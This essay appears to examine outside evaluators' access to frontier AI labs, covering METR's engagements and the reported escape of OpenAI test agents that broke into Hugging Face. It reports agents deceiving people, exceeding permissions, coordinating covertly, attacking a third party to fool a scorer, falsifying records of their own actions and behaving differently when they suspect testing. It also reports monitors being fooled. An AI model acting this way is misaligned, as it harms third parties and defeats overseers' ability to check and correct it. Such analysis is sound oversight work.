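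A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and more queries don't solve this, since each one is another test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning while it worked. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box tester could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

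Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic found internal signs that its Mythos Preview model knew it was being tested, without any mention of this in the text, 6.5% of the time. The model mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's full reasoning, its internal activations, the ability to fine-tune it and versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants them to be able to use any method a lab has for making a model treat a test as real. Apollo tests models for the labs and would benefit from more access, but experiments support its argument. They don't show that black-box tests are worthless, though. A black-box test of o3 would have found the covert behaviour but underestimated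 its frequency by about half. Relying on such a test is more dangerous with a model that misbehaves rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody is checking.

Logs of real work partly avoid the problem, because nobody was testing the model when it produced them, but outside investigators need access to the lab's records to read them.

### Records and staff

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues involved no documents or employees, though they suggest that others could study resources such as internal documentation and deployment logs in the same way. No one has comparably measured how much interviews help an auditor. The case for giving investigators access to records and staff is instead that a correct finding about a model can mislead people about the company.

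Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms of it. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. The lab may change a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit, so the tested system no longer exists. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that takes long chains of actions. A lab can also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights escapes all of that service's safeguards.

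An auditor can learn much of this from records. An account of how a lab used its computing power might reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. Release checklists and decision records show whether the lab followed its own policy. Interviews help the auditor judge how far to trust these records, for example by establishing who wrote a safety report and what pressure they were under.

Investigators can have access to records without access to the model, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in, when they could not query the main model involved. Some proposals blur this distinction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) defines three levels that combine the two, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The scale makes evaluations easier to compare and helps specify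 the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice calls for but does not define. But an investigator who wants to know why staff ignored an alarm may need comprehensive information and no access to the weights.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues base the access an auditor needs on how confident the auditor must be. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

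| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, some internal information about one system | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, sample logs, safety documents, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
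| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, any record, all relevant staff | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the lab's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. AAL-4 is meant to be good enough to verify a treaty between states that distrust each other.

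In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

The levels describe confidence in a judgement about a company's safety and security, which a government or an insurer might want. Many researchers ask smaller questions. A sociologist studying how a chatbot talks about immigrants, for example, does not need a multiyear engagement.

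### Which questions need which access

Black-box access is enough to answer most questions about how a released model behaves toward its users, such as whether it discriminates, makes factual errors or has a political slant. Researchers studying these questions mainly need a high query limit and the money to pay for the queries.

Outside investigators need some access to a model's internals to find out whether it is lying, behaves differently in tests or has dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They don't necessarily need a copy of the weights. In the lie-detection experiments, one hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and the o3 experiment depended on editing the model's reasoning. Investigators can also fine-tune a model through an interface that keeps the weights on the lab's servers.

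Outside researchers need access to a lab's records and staff to answer questions about its conduct, such as whether a manager overrode a warning before a release. They also need this access for most forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research.

To find out whether a lab is deliberately hiding something, an auditor has to be able to choose where to look and arrive with little notice. A lab could agree to this in a contract, but it would have less reason to sign if it had something to hide.

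Researchers can therefore answer only some of the questions with public access, and for the others it matters a great deal whether they depend on a lab's invitation. But a law that required only "white-box access" would give a fairness researcher more access than the work needs and leave an accident investigator without the logs. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and computing power for each audit objective. For questions about a lab's conduct, the rules would also have to cover documents and interviews.

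## What has access by invitation produced so far?

Most outsiders who get help from a frontier lab get it through a standing programme. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic gives free credits to people who study AI safety. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its o3 models before release. Labs also run fellowships, such as Anthropic's, which pays people to spend several months on a safety project with one of its researchers as mentor.

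These programmes suit researchers who mainly need to send a model a lot of queries. But credits buy only black-box access, early access only provides the same access sooner, and Anthropic told applicants to its first fellowship to expect to work with open models and public APIs. None of the programmes entitles a researcher to read agent logs or incident records, or to examine a model that the lab does not intend to sell. The ordinary grants are also small. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that three researchers who looked into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits in six days, which is 400 times the largest ordinary grant.

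Labs have granted deeper access through agreements they negotiate with one evaluator at a time. METR has had more of these agreements than most evaluators, and three of its engagements in 2026 illustrate what such access can produce.

### Four companies, one public report

The broadest access by invitation led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but the companies behind Grok and the leading Chinese models did not. METR wanted to know whether the agents that labs use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

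Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

Access by invitation has produced some evidence that could not have come from anywhere else. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions details of model architecture that established that none of the four companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. This matters because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a bad plan only if the model has to write the plan out. METR also needed to know whether the companies had trained their models to make this reasoning look legible, since a model might then write tidy text that hid what it was doing. The companies said they had not done so intentionally,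 and METR used their statements as evidence.

METR sorted what it learned into means, motive and opportunity. Agents had considerable means. They could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. In the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR's researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort.

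METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March but could not have made it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

An outsider with only public models could not have reached this conclusion, because it depends on models that were not publicly available and on how the companies monitored them. METR also assessed each company as an organisation, at a time not tied to a product launch, whereas most earlier risk assessments had looked at one model at its release.

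METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, and it made minor edits after they commented. Unlike some of METR's earlier arrangements, this one gave no company the right to approve the final text.

The companies still kept a good deal of control. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each could also leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the disclosures, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left.

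METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that it let this influence the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore more useful for judging the industry than any one company. An insurer would want to know which of the four companies had the worst monitoring, but is unlikely to learn this from the report.

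METR's assessment was also soon out of date. The assessment window closed on 16 March. OpenAI later reported that on 12 May, a week before METR published, agents in training at the company began using an internal system to leave each other messages. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. An assessor who comes every six or nine months can miss a problem that starts and spreads between visits, however good the access is during them.

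### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

A lab can also write its own assessment and let an outsider check it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section in May, using some unpublished material from Anthropic, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

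Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that mattered more because the sample was small. A reader with only the summary would have struggled to notice the error.

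METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which addressed only AI that automates research completely. METR thought AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research while people still did part of the work.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had accumulated since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR had tested the model's abilities, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. Some of this evidence existed only because Opus 4.6 was on sale and many people had used it. If a lab kept a model for internal use, there would be no evidence from public use, and a weak internal argument would be much more worrying.

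The immediate result was a revision of the report's text, though Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same. METR published two reviews, one of the report as it received it and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. It advised readers to use the original review and promised another review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the partial automation that METR had found missing, by estimating how much AI had sped up the company's research. It's hard to say how much METR's criticism contributed to this, because by then Anthropic had other reasons to study the question, including how much better its models had become.

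Readers have also learned more about what they are not allowed to see. For its assessment of Anthropic in October, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had used its power to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Readers can still estimate how much of the argument depends on the missing evidence, but they can't check it.

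In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defended showing evaluators what the company will not publish. It also announced that, following a pledge in September, a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Frontier Risk Report and the review of Anthropic's report dealt mainly with harm that had not happened. The investigation at OpenAI was about an actual break-in, and OpenAI asked for outside help while its own inquiry was still running.

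On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a large test of hacking skills, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Tens of thousands of agents took part, and each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Many of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

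Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about a different matter led OpenAI's security staff to look further, and by 20 July they had evidence that the attacker was probably OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood would spend two days at OpenAI and answer seven questions:

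- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's response.

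OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the internal system concerned on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are reasonable for a study of that attack, but they exclude the agents' first messages in May and the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

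METR took no payment, as is its policy, but accepted the free credits. The researchers could not query the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun part of the episode to see what the model would do if, for example, its task were possible. The researchers also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

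### Two invitations to return

OpenAI first supplied data that were far from complete. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the system that agents had used as a message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

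OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Before that visit, METR had proposed a much broader set of data, and offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the extra data because it would have needed much more time to assemble it.

The researchers then checked how much was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. Only three of those agents appeared in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then put together a fuller set of transcripts and invited the researchers back again on 15 and 16 August.

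This time they had about 1,300 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, they could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a probable author. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), by Jackson and Ford, journalists at the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during the last visit. The researchers learned only then that agents had managed to falsify entries in the records of their own actions, which the two-day investigation first planned would have missed. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries, all of them apparently small experiments.

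METR had no power to demand the additional data, but it could publish the fact that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI collected the larger set after receiving a draft that contained this warning. OpenAI's staff may simply have wanted the right answer, as their decision to replicate an unwelcome calculation suggests. The prospect of METR disclosing that its report covered a minority of the evidence may also have influenced them. This kind of pressure works only on a company that has already invited outsiders in and wants the result to be credible.

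The three researchers had the data but could not read it all themselves, because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under study. In one case, the analysis failed to spell out that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Nobody caught the model lying in its analysis, but METR could not rule out that it had.

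A law would not have solved this problem, because an inspector with the power to demand every record would have had the same mass of text to read. More people, more time and a trustworthy model from another company would each have helped.

### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis.

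OpenAI's report is the better source on what happened inside the company. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders linked to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its report also lists what the agents took, including four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

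The outside researchers reported much more about the agents. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The researchers also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Many press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, as Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The researchers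 used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. It classified this as the main motive for about 60%, and a search for solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The difference affects how to prevent such attacks. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by guarding the answers better. Agents that attack another company to deceive whoever grades them have a more general problem, which could appear in any task where they expect someone to check their work.

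The transcripts also show that many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. Several agents accepted that they would fail their own tasks so that they could gather information for the others. The researchers searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

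OpenAI's report alone would have given readers little of this material at first hand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, while METR's report quotes them at length. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR at least summarised the instructions, which made it clear that agents should solve each task only in the intended way, so they cannot be excused on the grounds that nobody had told them.

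OpenAI changed its description of the incident over the summer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood it primarily as a security issue, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The outside researchers probably contributed to that change, but it's impossible to say how much, because OpenAI's staff were studying the same transcripts.

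The two reports overlap least on OpenAI's own conduct. The public has independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of how its staff responded. The alert of 27 June, the decision to let the test continue and the resumption on 7 July reflect worst on the company, and only OpenAI reported them. It deserves credit for publishing them, but no outsider checked whether its account was complete, who made the decisions or what those people knew, because the agreement put OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident out of scope.

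### Redactions and dismissals

OpenAI used its right to redact the outside report. METR's private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

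The company also commented on several drafts, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting anyone after the next incident. It acknowledges that this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. Any effect these pressures had probably made the report milder, so they are unlikely to have led METR to exaggerate its more alarming findings.

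Jackson and Ford think the arrangement was inadequate however well the researchers did their work, because a company with every incentive to protect itself decided who investigated and what they saw. Cotra herself wrote after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily, but METR's report calls the exercise an excellent precedent. These judgements are compatible, because OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with outsiders without being forced to, and the agreement still put the most sensitive questions about the company off limits.

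After the investigation, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. They included Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it. Forlini reports the competing accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. Korbak says the company told him, in person and not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove.

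OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whose version is right. The dismissals could still affect later investigations. METR learned how OpenAI had assembled the data by questioning its staff, and employees who believe a colleague was fired for such conversations will be more careful in future ones. The three warned in a joint letter that the company might use the affair to end its work with METR or to narrow auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, one of four with outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

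METR was the evaluator in all three engagements, and its terms differed considerably from one to the next.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Review of Anthropic's risk report | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope | METR, which worked out the process with four companies | Anthropic's report supplied the argument that METR assessed | OpenAI set the dates; METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions |
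| What METR saw | The best internal models, their raw reasoning, information on internal use and monitoring | The risk report and additional non-public material | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers |
| What the company refused or left out | Permission to publish some supporting details | Enough evidence to establish the conclusion | Queries to the main model, direct access to data systems, scrutiny of OpenAI's own conduct |
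| Who controlled publication | METR wrote the report without needing approval; companies could redact their own information or leave silently | METR published its original review alongside an updated one | METR wrote the report; OpenAI could redact anything non-public |

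## Will labs keep opening up if no law requires it?

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to give METR access, so both companies must have expected to gain from it. One gain is trust. A bank that wants to run an AI agent on its customers' accounts can't check a lab's safety work, and may trust an outside evaluator more than the lab. Trust was scarce in September 2026, when four American labs endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics pointed out that a slowdown could preserve the labs' lead.

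Outsiders also find faults that a company would rather hear about from them than discover through an incident. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab can investigate an incident faster if it has settled the terms of access beforehand and the evaluators already know its systems.

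Labs learn from each other's disclosures too. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private. Researchers at AI companies therefore study rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle problems such as monitoring.

A lab may also hope to head off stricter rules, since legislators have less reason to require what companies already do. But some of the most open labs now want rules. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require labs to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation of his own. A lab that already bears the burden of scrutiny gains if its rivals must bear it too.

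These motives don't all favour publication. A lab gets its early warning even if the evaluator's findings stay private, and favourable findings build more trust than unfavourable ones.

### Why silence should look like bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose even unflattering facts without a law. Sanford Grossman (1981), writing about product warranties, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reasoned that buyers who know a seller is withholding information will assume the worst.

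Suppose labs' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its own quality and wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. It can prove its quality or say nothing, but it can't lie. If every lab kept quiet, outsiders would assume each had the average quality, 50, so every lab above 50 would do better by disclosing. Outsiders would then assume that the labs still silent averaged 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. Labs above 12.5 would follow, and so on, until only the worst lab had nothing to gain by disclosing.

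Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. Call the cost *c*, in the same units as quality, and let *t* be the quality of a lab that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. By disclosing, it gets *t* − *c*. By staying silent, it gets the average quality of all silent labs, which lie between 0 and *t*:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

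| Cost of disclosure | Labs that stay silent | What outsiders believe about a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except a lab of quality 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The worst 20% | 10 |
| 30 | The worst 60% | 30 |
| 50 | All | 50 |

With a disclosure cost of 10, a lab of quality 15 would get 5 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent. With a cost of 30, even an above-average lab of quality 55 stays silent. The labs that outsiders most need to see always stay silent. Each extra point of cost keeps another 2% of labs from disclosing.

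A penalty for silence leads more labs to disclose. If silence costs a lab *s*, the threshold becomes 2(*c* − *s*), so when disclosure costs 30, a penalty of 20 would reduce the share of silent labs from 60% to 20%. The penalty could be a fine, an insurer's higher premium or a large customer's refusal to buy. In this model, a law is necessary only if nobody else penalizes silence enough.

Charnock and colleagues list three drawbacks for frontier labs of giving outside evaluators access: the staff time it takes, the chance that an assessment will uncover improprieties with legal consequences, and the risk to intellectual property, which is greater on site because evaluators come across sensitive material by accident. The risk to intellectual property probably grows as a lab pulls ahead, since its methods become more valuable to competitors. A lab may therefore have the most reason to limit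 access when its research is moving fastest.

### Where real labs differ from the model

The argument assumes that outsiders know the lab has something to disclose. Ronald Dye (1985) showed that silence is safer if a company might simply have no evidence. Suppose that disclosure is free but one lab in five, of any quality, has never measured how safe it is. The threshold *t* is then the quality that outsiders would expect of a silent lab, averaged over labs that never looked and labs that are hiding a low result:

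t = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × t/100)

The solution is a quality threshold of about 31. Labs that measure their quality and find it lower can stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them apart from labs that never measured it.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic learned of three break-ins by its own models only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. The break-ins had happened months earlier, and Anthropic had not disclosed them because it did not know about them. Freedman and Hadfield conclude that the public has no way to know what it isn't being told. Voluntary disclosure also gives a lab that expects bad news a reason not to search its logs, though Anthropic did search and then published what it found.

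Labs can also say things that are true but vague. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Cotra thinks most of AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

Outsiders also have to notice when a lab stays silent and draw the right conclusion, and people are not very good at this. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could reveal or hide a number and another had to guess it. The guessers were not suspicious enough when the number was hidden, so players gained by hiding poor numbers. Alan Mathios (2000) found a similar pattern in American supermarkets. Low-fat salad dressings carried nutrition labels before any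 law required them, while many of the fattiest did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after labels became compulsory, which suggests that shoppers had not fully inferred the fat content from the missing labels.

The model's payoff is also too simple. Many customers care more about what an AI system can do than about how its maker monitors it, and an accident may hurt people who aren't customers. For example, Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's agents by switching to another AI provider.

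### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having outsiders test their models, reporting publicly on the models' limits and protecting unreleased weights. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

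The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A company could therefore score zero even if its weights were well protected, and an outsider could not tell whether it had kept this promise.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a framework, a company states which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. METR's list of published frameworks, which it started two days before the Paris summit, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Several other signatories had published nothing by the deadline, and xAI had only a draft, which it finished in August.

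Outsiders can check that a framework exists more easily than they can check that a company follows it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it some weeks later. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

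The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024, after companies had a chance to supply more information, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall reflects new questions and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

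IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, so a company that wants a high score can get one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. If so, publishing scores can pressure a lab to avoid last place without getting it to disclose what a serious investigator would need.

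### The pledges of September 2026

Labs offered much more in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, signalled general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

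These pledges left most of the terms open. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions:

- A lab should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
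- Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the lab's staff.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and be able to speak directly to the lab's board. The lab may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, within a time limit.
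- The lab should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding should be secure even then.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as one way to put such conditions into practice. Early uses include METR's four-company risk report and work by the evaluators Transluce and SecureBio. With a standard, a small non-profit doesn't have to negotiate every clause alone with a very large company, and readers can see where an evaluator accepted less than the standard terms.

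On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This arrangement does not seem to meet the condition about other significant business, because a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation contract.

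Anthropic is paying for the work directly. It conceded in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from labs, and in August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Olson notes that industry sceptics still object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that many safety organisations employ former lab staff and accept free use of the labs' models.

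### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had written that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over publication, because they feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

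The labs have some reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But having lab staff listen in and limiting each evaluator to one lab would both make the evaluations worse. An engineer will probably be less candid about a manager's decision when a colleague is listening. Few organisations can do this work, and if each could evaluate only one lab, readers would find it harder to compare labs.

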